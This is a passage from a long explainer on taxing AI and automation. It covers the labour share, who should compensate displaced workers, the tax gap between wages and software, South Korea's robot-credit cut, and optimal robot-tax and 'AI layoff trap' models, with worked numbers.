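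Nordhaus's estimate also doesn't show that the people who lose from automation are among those who gain from it. For Carla to buy as much with $15,000 as she used to buy with $40,000, the prices she pays would all have to fall by 62.5 percent.

### Bargaining over the split

Some economists think debates about taxation start too late, after employers and workers have already divided the income. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that ordinary people shared in the gains from technology only when they had enough power to insist on it and inventors created new work for them. In medieval England, windmills and better farming raised output, but landowners and the church took most of the increase. After the Second World War, American carmakers automated heavily while a strong union won higher pay and training for new tasks. Acemoglu and Johnson also want tax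 reform, but they argue against relying on taxes alone.

In 1960, the dockworkers' union on the US west coast accepted new cargo-handling machines. In return, employers promised not to lay off registered dockworkers and paid about $5 million a year into a fund for their pensions and guaranteed earnings. In 2023, hotel workers in Las Vegas won severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates their jobs. Such agreements are now rare because only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes of the long fall in the labour share. Talking Points Memo argues in *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* that the Trump administration's union and corporate tax policies have made the fall worse.

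A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, so clerks would have to negotiate before software can do their jobs, as the dockworkers did with their 1960 agreement. Higher wages can also give the employer more reason to automate. Unions mostly protect people who already have jobs. The 1960 agreement did little for young men who would have become dockworkers ten years later. A similar agreement would do little for graduates whom an employer never hires, but taxes and transfers can reach them.

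Shorter working hours are another way to share the gains. Suppose ten people in an office each work 40 hours a week, and AI removes a fifth of the work. The employer can dismiss two of them or cut everybody's week to 32 hours. If weekly pay stays the same, the workers receive the whole gain as free time and the employer saves nothing on wages. If hourly pay stays the same, everybody loses a fifth of their income and the employer saves as much as it would by dismissing two people. Bargaining determines where the outcome falls between these extremes.

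There is little evidence that shorter hours create jobs. Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá found that France's 35-hour law did not raise total employment. Jennifer Hunt found that hourly pay in Germany rose enough to make up for union-negotiated cuts in hours, so labour became more expensive. Supporters can reply that free time is worth having even if it doesn't create jobs. Sharing hours is also harder across occupations, because a displaced clerk can't take over a nurse's shift.

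### Who should pay

Ana owns the translation agency, made the decision and profited from it, so she may seem the obvious person to compensate Carla. American states already charge many employers higher unemployment insurance taxes if they lay off more people. The economists Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole have argued for this kind of charge, so that firms consider the cost of unemployment benefits before dismissing anyone.

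But the gains often go to a different employer from the one that cuts jobs. In French manufacturing, firms that bought robots grew and their competitors shrank. If Ana's lower prices ruined a rival agency, a charge on layoffs would fall on the rival. A new company that used AI from the start and never employed translators would pay nothing. Employers might also hire fewer people if dismissing them later cost more.

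Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to tax the companies that sell AI. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), published by The American Prospect, he argues that they stand to make billions by helping employers cut staff. He would welcome slower adoption because it gives workers time to adapt. He responds to the objection that a tax would help China by arguing that workers in both countries would lose such a race and only the rich would win.

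His case is strongest when a company advertises its product as a replacement for staff. It is weaker for a general-purpose model that displaces Carla, makes Ben more productive and helps a student with her homework. The seller often can't tell these uses apart, and it may pass the tax on to all three customers.

If general taxation funds Carla's support, nobody has to prove that AI, rather than imports or a recession, eliminated her job. The money can also come from the many people who each gain a little from cheaper translation. Carla gets the same help as a factory worker who lost his job for another reason, which seems fair, since their rent is equally hard to pay. However, general taxes in the United States fall mainly on wages, so a nurse could pay more towards Carla's support than a shareholder whose gains are untaxed because he hasn't sold his shares.

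In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, the economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025) gives a reason to tax AI's owners that doesn't depend on blaming them. He thinks one purpose of taxation is to make people accept the economic system as legitimate, and that this can matter more than the investment a tax on capital discourages. The argument depends on public opinion, so it would give no reason to tax the owners if most people thought they deserved everything they earned.

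The last option is for Carla to bear the loss herself. A job is not property, her higher pay in good years may have included something for the risk, and she has benefited all her life from machines that displaced other people. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished between bad luck that people knowingly risk and bad luck they could not reasonably have avoided. By this standard, somebody who trained as a translator in 2000 has a better claim to compensation than somebody who starts today. But even a well-informed student has to choose some career, and it is hard to say which ones will be safe for forty years.

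### Does the public own part of the models?

Developers train AI models on books, websites, computer code and other material that millions of people produced, often without asking them. The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that this entitles the public to a share of the profits, because the models would be worthless without people's data. They propose collecting that share as company stock.

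The models would also be worthless without chips, electricity or engineers, and these inputs can't each deserve the whole value. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion trained its model on 15 trillion tokens. If all the value came from the text and every token counted equally, each would be worth 10 cents, and a 100,000-word novel of about 130,000 tokens would earn its author $13,000. But the model would be practically as good without that novel, so by this measure the author is owed almost nothing. Neither calculation is obviously right. A group of writers large enough to withhold its work together could demand far more than its members could separately.

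Others object that people also learn from books without owing the authors a share of their salaries, but a student usually buys or borrows the book and can't then produce millions of pages a day in competition with its author. American courts have so far treated how a company obtained the books as important. In 2025, a judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but not keep a library of pirated ones. The company then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

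Even if developers owe something for the data, they may not owe it to the public of one country. A Kenyan journalist whose articles helped train a model would get nothing from an American fund, while an American who has never published a word would get a full share. Royalties would match payments to contributions more closely, but they would do little for a lorry driver who loses his job to a self-driving lorry. Supporters of a public share can instead argue that AI depends on a shared inheritance that nobody in particular produced, such as language and centuries of science. That would justify equal payments, but drug companies and chipmakers depend on the same inheritance, so the argument supports taxing all large profits rather than those from AI alone.

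## How taxes treat workers and machines today

Governments already tax profits, including those from AI, but most tax wages more heavily. When an employer replaces a worker with software, tax revenue can therefore fall even if output stays the same. Economists disagree about how much this difference encourages firms to automate.

### One job and one piece of software

Suppose an American insurer needs a year of claims processing. At the start of the year, it can spend $100,000 on a clerk or on software that lasts a year. Either way, the work brings in $106,000 at the end of the year, and the extra $6,000 is a normal return.

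If the insurer hires the clerk, the $100,000 covers a salary of $92,900 and the employer's payroll tax of 7.65 percent. She pays another 7.65 percent out of her salary and, in this example, 10 percent in income tax. She takes home about $76,500, and the government collects about $23,500.

The 21 percent federal tax on company profits treats the two choices alike if the insurer can deduct the software's full price immediately, as it can with wages.

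| What the government collects | Clerk | Software | Software bought with a loan at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax | $14,200 | $0 | $0 |
| Income tax on the salary | $9,300 | $0 | $0 |
| Profit tax saved by deducting the $100,000 | −$21,000 | −$21,000 | −$21,000 |
| Profit tax on the $106,000 | $22,260 | $22,260 | $22,260 |
| Profit tax saved by deducting interest | $0 | $0 | −$1,260 |
| Total | $24,760 | $1,260 | $0 |

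The $1,260 in the middle column equals a year's interest, at 6 percent, on the $21,000 the government gave up at the start of the year, so the government gains nothing overall. Immediate deduction therefore exempts a normal return from tax. With a loan, the government subsidises the purchase unless the lender pays enough tax on the interest to offset the subsidy.

If the insurer had to spread the deduction over three years, it would still save $21,000 in tax, but the delay would cost it about $1,170. So nearly all the gap between the clerk and the software comes from the taxes on her pay.

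Those taxes can change the insurer's decision. The clerk would accept $76,500 in take-home pay, but employing her costs $100,000, so the insurer replaces her with software priced at $90,000. This effect depends on who bears the taxes. If workers bear them entirely through lower wages, as in the barista example, abolishing them would raise the clerk's take-home pay but leave her cost to the insurer at $100,000, so the taxes would not favour software.

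The government may also lose less revenue than the table shows. The software company pays taxable wages to its programmers, and the clerk may find another job. Part of her payroll tax earns her a state pension, which makes it less of a burden than an ordinary tax.

### Effective tax rates in the United States

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the effective tax rate on labour was 25.5 percent in the 2010s, compared with about 10 percent on equipment and software. The rate on equipment and software had been about 20 percent in 2000 and fell to about 5 percent after a 2017 tax law.

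The estimated tax rate on labour combines the 15.3 percent payroll tax with an average income tax of about 10 percent for the bottom 95 percent of earners. It also allows for health insurance and other benefits, which are untaxed but worth only about 65 cents to a worker for each dollar the employer spends. Benefit payments to people out of work can act as a further tax on employment, because the government saves money when somebody takes a job. Including these payments raises the rate to 33.5 percent.

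Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the tax rate on capital separately for each type of asset and company, and for purchases financed with shares or with debt, then averaged the results. They used the tax that companies actually paid, which was 17.5 percent of profits in 2018, rather than the official rate of 21 percent. They then added the tax that shareholders and lenders pay, which is low on average because pension funds and other untaxed investors own much of the stock and debt. About half of the fall in the capital tax rate since 2000 came from rules that let firms deduct purchases sooner.

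Comparing the 25.5 percent rate on labour with the 10 percent rate on software understates the gap, because the labour tax applies to the whole cost of a worker, while the software tax applies only to the owner's return after subtracting the software's loss in value. A $100,000 program loses about $23,400 of its value in a year, and its owner needs a return of about $4,300 after tax. The 10 percent tax on the return adds less than $500, which is under 2 percent of the program's yearly cost of about $28,000.

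Critics dispute both the estimated tax rates and the conclusions drawn from them. The Congressional Budget Office estimated higher rates on capital, mainly because it left out temporary rules that allow faster deductions. ITIF (2020), a think tank that promotes technological innovation, disputed a similar comparison in another MIT report and warned that higher taxes on machinery would significantly reduce wage growth. The Tax Foundation objects that the argument ignores what cashiers can produce elsewhere once self-checkouts replace them. The model does let displaced workers move to other tasks, so the disagreement is about how well they do there.

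A low tax on normal returns is also partly deliberate. Many economists recommend it because taxing these returns discourages saving and investment, which eventually lowers wages. On that view, a gap between the tax rates on labour and capital doesn't by itself show that the tax system is badly designed.

### The 2025 tax law and the technology companies

The estimate of 5 percent reflects the 2017 law, which let firms deduct the full price of equipment immediately until the end of 2022. The share they could deduct immediately then fell in steps to 40 percent at the start of 2025. In July 2025, Congress permanently restored the full deduction for equipment and most software acquired after 19 January 2025. The 2025 law also let firms immediately deduct the cost of research in the United States, including writing software. The effective rate on equipment and software is therefore probably close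 to 5 percent again.

The law helps companies that build AI more directly than those that use it. A company that buys chips for a data centre can now deduct their full price in the first year. Most employers pay for AI by the month or by usage, and they could always deduct those fees immediately. They gain from the new law mainly if cheaper data centres lead to lower AI prices.

The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, calculated that five technology companies received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025 (cited in Ramzanali's 2026 Vanderbilt University report, *34 Ways to Tax AI*).

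| Company | Federal tax breaks in 2025 | Effective federal tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $18.7 billion | 2.4% |
| Alphabet | $18.4 billion | 7.9% |
| Amazon | $17.4 billion | 1.4% |
| Meta | $13.7 billion | 3.6% |
| Nvidia | $6.8 billion | not given |

Some of this tax is only postponed. Suppose a company makes $100 billion before equipment costs and spends $80 billion on servers. If it deducts the full cost immediately, it pays tax on $20 billion that year but has nothing left to deduct for those servers in later years. The government eventually collects the postponed tax, without interest, although a company that buys more servers every year can keep postponing it. ITEP's total covers all federal tax breaks, so immediate deduction explains only part of it.

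Ramzanali reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were paying no federal corporate income tax as of October 2026 because they were not profitable. If they become profitable, they can use past losses to reduce their tax for years.

### Firms that got a tax break hired more people

Since 2001, a tax break called bonus depreciation has let firms deduct part or all of the cost of equipment early. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) found that in American factories between 1997 and 2011, employment rose at the firms that benefited most from the policy. It should have fallen there if the tax break led firms to replace workers.

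The policy most benefits factories that would otherwise have to deduct the cost of their equipment slowly. Curtis and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare the third of factories that stood to gain most with the rest. The two groups had followed similar trends before the policy began. Relative to the rest, the factories that stood to gain most then increased their investment by 15.8 percent, and by 2011 they had a 7.8 percent larger stock of equipment and 9.5 percent more employees. The number of production workers grew by 11.5 percent, faster than the number of other staff.

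Cheaper equipment gives a factory a reason to use machines instead of people, but it also lowers costs, so the factory can sell more and needs more of every input, including workers. The researchers estimate that this growth in scale accounted for 90 percent of the effect on production jobs. Since those jobs grew faster than the factories' overall scale, factories seem to have needed more operators for the new machines.

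Workers' average pay fell by 2.7 percent, which the researchers attribute entirely to changes in the workforce, as the factories took on more young people, women, Black and Hispanic workers, and people with less education. Productivity did not rise, so the policy created jobs without the higher wages that its supporters often promise.

Some of the new jobs may have replaced jobs at competing firms, as with the French and Spanish firms that bought robots. But Curtis and colleagues found similar effects in data for whole industries within each state, and Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato found that employment rose by about 2 percent more in counties that stood to gain more from the policy. Neither result rules out losses elsewhere in the country.

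The factory study is good evidence that a general tax break for equipment doesn't have to destroy jobs, but it is much weaker evidence about AI. A new press or lathe often needs an operator, whereas a company may buy an AI agent because it doesn't need one. A factory can also win customers across the world when its costs fall, but cheaper bookkeeping may attract few extra clients. Expansion may therefore save fewer jobs in some of the occupations AI affects most.

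The result also conflicts less directly with Acemoglu and colleagues than it seems to. In their task model, machines cause harm by taking over people's work, but the factories may mostly have bought equipment for work that was already automated.

### South Korea's "robot tax"

Starting in 2002, South Korea let firms subtract part of the cost of automated equipment from their tax bill. In 2018, it reduced this credit from 5 to 3 percent of the cost for medium-sized firms and from 3 to 1 percent for large ones, while small firms kept their 7 percent. A medium-sized firm that bought a $100,000 robot could then subtract $3,000 from its tax bill instead of $5,000. Robots still received a subsidy, though a smaller one, but news media described the change as a robot tax, and Yoon's *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* (2017) presented it as a first step towards one.

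Braun (2026) evaluated the change with four co-authors in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*. After the change, Korean industries installed about 30 percent fewer robots than comparable Japanese ones. Within Korea, installations fell most in industries where the lower rates applied to many firms.

That is a very large response to an effective price rise of 2 percent. Part of it may have other causes, since the new government also cut large companies' research credits and raised other taxes. Korean installations had already begun to fall in 2017, even though firms that expected a lower credit had a reason to buy robots early. The estimate is statistically significant with one method but narrowly misses significance with another.

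The effect on jobs was much smaller, and affected firms did not, on average, hire significantly more people. Employment rose by about 4 percent at firms that Braun classifies as having easy access to money, based on their size and age. Their total spending on staff hardly changed, which suggests that the new jobs were low-paid. These firms kept investing as much as before, and their sales and profits improved, so the old credit may have led them to buy robots that weren't worth their full price. Firms with less access to money cut their investment and did not hire more people.

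The abstract of a working-paper version, *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* by Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, presents higher employment as a general result for affected firms, a stronger claim than the full results support. A separate study by Kang, Lee and Quach found that employment rose by 3.8 percent and earnings per worker fell at firms with revenues of 50 to 200 billion won (roughly $40 million to $150 million). In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) interpret that study as a sign that such a policy could create jobs cost-effectively.

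The debate has since returned to Korea, where an opinion article in The Korea Times (2025) opposed taxes on robots or AI tokens. It called instead for investment credits of 10 percent for firms of every size and 25 percent for technologies the government considers strategic, arguing that Korea could not count on AI to raise productivity quickly without such help.

### Tax revenue when the labour share falls

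Wenger estimates that taxes on labour supply two-thirds of US federal revenue, which is at the lower end of estimates; Ramzanali puts the share at about three-quarters. If income moves from wages to profits, governments can make up the lost revenue by raising the tax rate on wages, but only up to a point. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive a ceiling on the revenue a tax on labour can raise.

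Let α be the capital share, the part of output that goes to the owners of capital, so that the labour share is 1 − α. Let τ be the tax rate on labour income, and let ε measure how labour supply responds to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, people work about 0.5 percent less when their take-home pay falls by 1 percent. The derivation has four steps:

1. A higher tax rate reduces work, so the amount of labour is proportional to (1 − τ)^ε.
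2. With a fixed stock of machines, 1 percent less labour reduces output by only (1 − α) percent. Labour income is a constant share of output, so it is proportional to (1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α)).
3. Revenue is the tax rate multiplied by labour income, so it is proportional to τ × (1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α)).
4. Revenue peaks where the gain from a slightly higher rate equals the loss from less work, that is, where 1/τ = ε(1 − α)/(1 − τ). Solving for the rate gives τ = 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)).

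Multiplying this rate by the labour share gives the ceiling:

Maximum revenue as a share of output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

When ε is 0.5, the ceiling falls quickly as the capital share rises. The last column shows how much revenue a tax at today's effective rate of 25.5 percent would raise.

| Capital share | Rate that raises the most | Ceiling, as a share of output | Revenue at a 25.5% rate |
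|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 75% | 50% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 33% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 10% | 3% |

American governments collect about 25 percent of output in taxes. By this formula, a tax on labour alone could not raise that much once the labour share fell below about 29 percent. The US labour share is far above that level, but the tax would become politically unworkable well before the share fell that far, because few voters would accept a rate near 75 percent.

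The formula may also give too high a ceiling, because it ignores any fall in investment when people work less. If investment fell enough to keep the amount of machinery per worker unchanged, the ceiling at a capital share of one-third would be about 44 percent instead of 50.

Revenue in dollars may still rise if output grows fast enough. If capital's share of income rose from one-third to 60 percent and the tax rate stayed at 25.5 percent, output would have to grow by 67 percent to keep revenue from labour steady. That would take between ten and eleven years at 5 percent a year. If capital's share reached 90 percent, output would have to be almost seven times as large. Korinek and Lockwood accept that labour income could rise in absolute terms, but they still expect governments to look for other revenue because inequality would probably grow.

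Governments would recover some of the lost revenue by taxing the owners of capital, and the amount depends on the kind of profit they make. If $100 billion moves from wages to normal returns on equipment and software, the US government loses about $25 billion in taxes on labour and gains $5 billion to $10 billion at the effective rates of the past 15 years. If the money becomes rent, meaning profit above the normal return, deducting investment costs immediately doesn't shelter it, and the 21 percent profit tax alone could raise as much as $21 billion. Large technology companies' actual tax rates in 2025 suggest that the government would collect much less while they are still investing so heavily.

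Social Security, the US state pension, could run short even if total tax revenue held up, because it depends mainly on payroll taxes. By law it can't pay out more than its own funds hold, so Congress would have to give it money from other taxes or let pensions fall.

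## Whether automation itself should be taxed

Most economists who study taxation advise governments to tax what people earn and spend, not machines, and to let firms buy whatever equipment they find most useful. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees gave this advice its theoretical basis in 1971. Economists who favour a robot tax usually begin by rejecting one of Diamond and Mirrlees's assumptions.

### The case for leaving machines alone

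Diamond and Mirrlees defended production efficiency, the principle that taxes should not distort how firms choose among inputs. Suppose a warehouse replaces a packer it pays $50,000 a year with a robot that does the same work for $40,000 a year. She can find another job that pays $42,000, which is also what she adds to output there. The warehouse gains $10,000 and she loses $8,000, so the country is $2,000 a year better off.

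Suppose a warehouse owner would gain $10,000 by replacing a packer with a robot, and the packer would lose $8,000. A robot tax of $11,000 would save her job, but the government would collect nothing because the owner wouldn't buy the robot, and the country would lose the $2,000 net gain. If the government instead let the owner buy the robot, took $8,000 from him and gave it to the packer, she would be no worse off and he would still be $2,000 ahead.

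Diamond and Mirrlees proved that, whatever distribution of income a government wants, taxing people rather than firms' inputs leaves more output to share. The proof assumes competitive markets and no untaxed rent. It also assumes, as Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles explain in *Should Robots be Taxed?* (2017), that the government can tax each kind of work at its own rate, even when a packer and an engineer earn the same amount.

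Jackson and Kanik model what a government with such powers could do. In their model, people work fixed hours, so taxing wages does not reduce output, but taxing AI does. The government therefore taxes the workers who build AI and pays the workers whom AI replaces. To maintain the replaced workers' old standard of living, the tax rate has to rise at first, but it can fall later because the builders' incomes keep growing. For everyone to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising.

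Taxing wages more heavily than software doesn't necessarily violate production efficiency. A payroll tax may lead people to work less, but if wages adjust, firms still make the best use of those who do work. When wages adjust slowly, the tax alone can lead an employer to choose software over a worker. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026), the economist Raghuram Rajan suggests offsetting this bias toward software with a tax on AI tokens that starts low and rises with experience. Cutting payroll tax would reduce the same bias without taxing machines, but would also reduce government revenue.

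### What the government cannot see

Governments tax income without knowing what kind of worker earned it. Most arguments for a robot tax start from this problem, which Mirrlees analysed in 1971.

Suppose an engineer earns $60 an hour and a machine operator earns $20. The operator works 40 hours a week for $800, and the government wants to top up incomes at that level. The engineer could work 13 hours and 20 minutes a week, also earn $800, and collect the same top-up. The more generous the top-up, the more engineers would do this, which limits how much the government can offer.

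Suppose a tax on robots raises the operator's wage to $21 an hour and lowers the engineer's to $57. The operator earns $840, and the engineer would have to work nearly 15 hours to earn as much. Cutting back to an operator's income is less attractive to the engineer than before, so the government can support operators more generously.

The economist Hisahiro Naito showed in 1999 that this can justify giving up some production efficiency. The argument works only if robots change the two wages by different percentages. If robots lowered both wages by 5 percent, the engineer could still match the operator's income in 13 hours and 20 minutes, and taxing robots would not help.

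The best tax on robots is usually small because the economic loss it causes grows faster than its benefit. A 1 percent tax prevents only purchases of robots worth less than 1 percent more than their price, so the economy loses very little. A 2 percent tax prevents about twice as many purchases, and the average loss on each is about twice as large. The total loss is therefore about four times as large, while the effect on wages only doubles.

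### A tax that ends when today's workers retire

In the main model of Guerreiro and colleagues, people choose an occupation when they start work, keep it for forty years and then retire. Robots replace people in routine occupations, make other workers more productive and get cheaper over time. The best policy in this model is to tax robots at 7 percent in the first decade, 3 percent in the second, 1 percent in the third and nothing after that.

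The tax ends because later generations can choose a different occupation. The first routine workers have already chosen theirs, so supporting them doesn't attract anyone else into routine work. Equally generous support for later generations would encourage more of them to train for it.

A government would find it hard to keep to this plan. Thirty years later, another group of routine workers will be unable to change occupation, and taxing robots for their benefit will look attractive again. If young people expect such a tax, more of them will choose routine work.

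The plan also assumes that young people know which occupations are safe. They could reasonably guess that robots would replace welders before engineers, but many students who chose programming in 2020 were following good advice at the time. If nobody can predict what AI will do next, new workers are in much the same position as the first generation, which is a reason to keep the tax longer.

Bill Gates has supported a robot tax for a different reason, which is to replace the taxes that displaced workers used to pay. Guerreiro and colleagues see no need for this, because automation raises total tax revenue in their model. But everyone who gains in the model is a well-paid worker whose wages the government already taxes. Revenue could fall if the gains went to shareholders instead.

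### Robots and the middle of the pay scale

Thuemmel (2018), in *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, divides workers into three groups, with routine workers in the middle of the wage distribution. Machine operators, for example, earn less than engineers but more than cleaners. A robot tax raises operators' wages relative to both, which narrows their gap with engineers but widens their gap with cleaners. In theory, the best policy could therefore be to subsidize robots.

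Using American wage data, Thuemmel calculated that the best tax rate is 1.8 percent if people can't change occupation, with a benefit worth $21.14 per person a year. If they can change occupation, some move into routine work for the higher wage and push that wage back down. The best rate is then 0.86 percent, and the benefit is $9.22 per person a year.

In the published version, Thuemmel (2023) found that it is best to subsidize robots while they are expensive and tax them once they are cheaper. Either way, most of the benefit came from improving the income tax, and taxing robots differently from other equipment added almost nothing.

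In these models, the size of the robot tax depends a good deal on what kind of income tax the government can use. Thuemmel notes that an early version of the study by Guerreiro and colleagues produced robot taxes of up to 10 percent when the government could design the income tax freely, and up to 30 percent when it had to use a simpler one.

### From wage data to a tax rate

The estimate of 1 to 3.7 percent that Dizikes reported comes from *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2019). The paper's formula requires neither a detailed model of factories or occupations nor a judgment about how much more a dollar matters to a poor person than to a rich one.

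Suppose firms install one more robot and pay gaps widen. The government then adjusts the income tax so that people at every point on the pay scale are exactly as well off as before. To do this, it has to tax away what high earners gained, which discourages work and reduces income tax revenue. The best tax on the robot equals this loss of revenue. As a share of the robot's price, it is:

Robot tax = the sum, over all wage levels, of T × P × ε/(1 + ε) × G

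- T is the marginal income tax rate, the share of an extra dollar of earnings that goes to the government. If T is zero, the government loses nothing when people work less, and the robot tax is zero.
- P is total pay at that wage level divided by the country's total spending on robots.
- ε is again the response of people's work to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, ε/(1 + ε) is one-third, so pay gaps that are 1 percent wider reduce work by a third of a percent.
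- G is the percentage by which pay gaps widen when the number of robots rises by 1 percent.

Costinot and Werning took the effect of robots on wages from Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of American commuting zones. Total US pay was about 245 times spending on robots. A simplified calculation with the same T and G at every wage level comes close to Costinot and Werning's results if T is 25 percent and G is 0.0018. At that value of G, 10 percent more robots would widen a $10,000 pay gap by less than $2.

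| ε | ε/(1 + ε) | Simplified calculation | Costinot and Werning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 3.7% | 3.7% |

Robots' small effect on pay gaps can justify a noticeable tax on them because total pay is so much larger than spending on robots. Imports from China widened pay gaps by a similar amount, but total pay was just 26 times spending on those imports, so the best tariff was only between 0.03 and 0.11 percent.

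Comparisons between commuting zones miss benefits that every zone shares. This matters less for the tax than it did for total jobs or wages, because the tax formula uses only pay gaps. A benefit that raised everyone's real pay by the same percentage would leave the tax unchanged.

The best tax on robots may fall as they spread. If spending on robots rose fivefold and nothing else in the formula changed, a 3.7 percent tax would drop to about 0.7 percent. Costinot and Werning also construct an example in which the best tax falls even though cheaper robots keep increasing inequality and the government cares only about the poorest people. This can happen because the tax depends on the harm from one more robot, which can shrink while the total harm from all robots grows. Under other assumptions, the best tax could rise.

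Robots widened pay gaps, but if AI mainly holds down the pay of lawyers and programmers, G is negative and the formula favours subsidising AI rather than taxing it.

### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

The robot taxes described so far help a government redistribute income. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2023) give a reason to slow automation even if the government doesn't care about redistribution. Displaced workers take time to find new work and can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime.

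Suppose automation costs Carla $20,000 while she retrains, but gives her $30,000 five years later through higher wages and cheaper goods. If a bank lent her the $20,000 at 5 percent interest, she would owe about $25,500 after five years and have about $4,500 left after repaying it. But banks rarely lend to people without a job, so she has to cut her spending while her income is lowest.

The firm that automates Carla's job weighs its costs today against its later profits, discounted at the market interest rate. Carla would pay a much higher rate to have some of her future income now, but the firm has no reason to take this into account. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that firms automate too much. The government can stop taxing automation after roughly 40 years, once displaced workers have found other jobs or retired.

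Loans or benefits for displaced workers would address the problem more directly. A tax on automation is useful in this model only because the government can't provide enough of them.

### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that automation can harm even the firms that choose it. When a firm replaces its workers, those workers have less to spend, and other firms lose most of the resulting sales.

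In their model, N identical firms each have L jobs, and each chooses the share of them to automate, a. Three quantities determine the outcome:

- s is the saving from each automated job, which equals the wage minus the cost of AI.
- ℓ is the spending that all the firms together lose for each automated job. It equals λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage, η is the share of lost income that displaced workers recover from new jobs or benefits, and λ is the share of their income that workers spend on these firms' products.
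- k measures how quickly jobs become more expensive to automate as a firm automates more of them.

If ā is the average share automated across all N firms, and Π₀ is a firm's profit when nobody automates, then:

Profit = Π₀ + L × (s·a − ℓ·ā − ½k·a²)

The firm keeps the whole saving, s, on each job it automates. But automating one more of its own jobs raises the average by only 1/N as much, so the firm bears only ℓ/N of the lost spending. It keeps automating until s − ℓ/N − k·a = 0, which gives:

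Each firm deciding alone: a = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms decided together to maximise their combined profit, they would count all the lost spending:

All firms deciding together: a = (s − ℓ) / k

Suppose there are ten firms, the wage is $50,000 and AI costs $15,000 per job, so s is $35,000. If displaced workers recover 30 percent of their income, and workers spend half their income on these firms' products, ℓ is $17,500. With k at $50,000, the results are:

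| | Share automated | Change in profit per original job |
|---|---|---|
| The ten firms decide together | 35% | +$3,060 |
| Each firm decides alone | 66.5% | +$580 |
| One firm stays at 35% while the others automate 66.5% | 35% at that firm | −$1,900 at that firm |

All ten firms would be better off at 35 percent, but any firm that holds back alone loses money. A voluntary agreement would probably collapse, because each firm could gain by breaking it. More competitors make the problem worse, since each bears a smaller share of the lost spending. A monopolist avoids the problem because it bears all of the lost spending itself.

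A profit tax doesn't change how many jobs a firm chooses to automate. If the government takes 25 percent of profits, the firm keeps 75 cents of each dollar of profit whatever it decides, so the most profitable choice stays the same. A basic income doesn't change the choice either, because it adds the same amount to the firm's sales however many jobs the firm automates. The firm still gains by automating 66.5 percent of them.

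A tax of τ on each automated job does change the choice, because it lowers the saving from s to s − τ:

a = (s − τ − ℓ/N) / k

Setting τ at ℓ(1 − 1/N) makes the firm pay for the part of the lost spending that falls on the other firms. This is a Pigouvian tax, equal to the harm a decision causes to others. In the example, the tax is $15,750, and each firm then automates 35 percent of its jobs. The tax more than doubles the cost of AI, whereas the robot taxes in the other models add a few percent.

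Unlike a basic income, money aimed at displaced workers reduces the problem. If these workers recovered 80 percent of their lost income instead of 30 percent, ℓ would fall to $5,000 and the best tax to $4,500. If their new jobs paid more than the old ones, firms would automate too little, and the government should subsidise automation.

### How much the trap depends on its assumptions

In the basic model, firms always sell everything they produce, so when spending falls, prices fall and customers get the same goods for less money. Economists usually treat this as a transfer from sellers to buyers, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count only the firms' loss and leave out the buyers' gain. They acknowledge, when discussing more productive AI, that measuring everything in dollars understates what people can consume. Leaving out the buyers' gain weakens their claim that automation beyond the joint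 optimum makes both workers and owners worse off.

The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on these firms' products. In the example, automating a job removes $17,500 of workers' spending but saves the firm $35,000. If owners spent half of that saving on the firms' products, their spending would replace the lost sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this spending and find that it narrows the gap without closing it. If owners spent half their profits this way, each firm in the example would still automate about 64 percent of its jobs.

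But even in that version, what firms pay for AI and its installation never returns to them as sales. In reality, it becomes income for programmers, electricians and the owners of AI companies. If everyone who received the firms' money spent the same share of it on the firms' products as the workers did, total sales would not fall and there would be no trap. Rich people save more of their income than workers do, so some loss of spending is plausible, but probably much less than in the basic model.

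The model has no central bank, which would usually cut interest rates when spending falls across an economy, encouraging people to borrow for houses and firms to borrow for buildings and equipment. Rate cuts don't always work well. After the 2008 financial crisis, US interest rates were close to zero for years while unemployment remained high. So the trap is more plausible after a sudden wave of layoffs, when rates are already low, than as a permanent result of automation.

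Exporters lose few customers when they dismiss their own workers. If workers in the example spent 5 percent of their income on the firms' products instead of 50 percent, ℓ would fall to $1,750 and the best tax to $1,575. If only one country taxed automation, the tax could also drive automation abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that countries coordinate or adopt border charges like those used in carbon policy.

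By Baker's figures, American profits were a record share of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. If the trap were already operating on a large scale, profits should instead be falling while firms lay off workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that displacement has so far been too small and slow to produce this pattern, and they describe the trap as a vulnerability that may not have caused harm yet.

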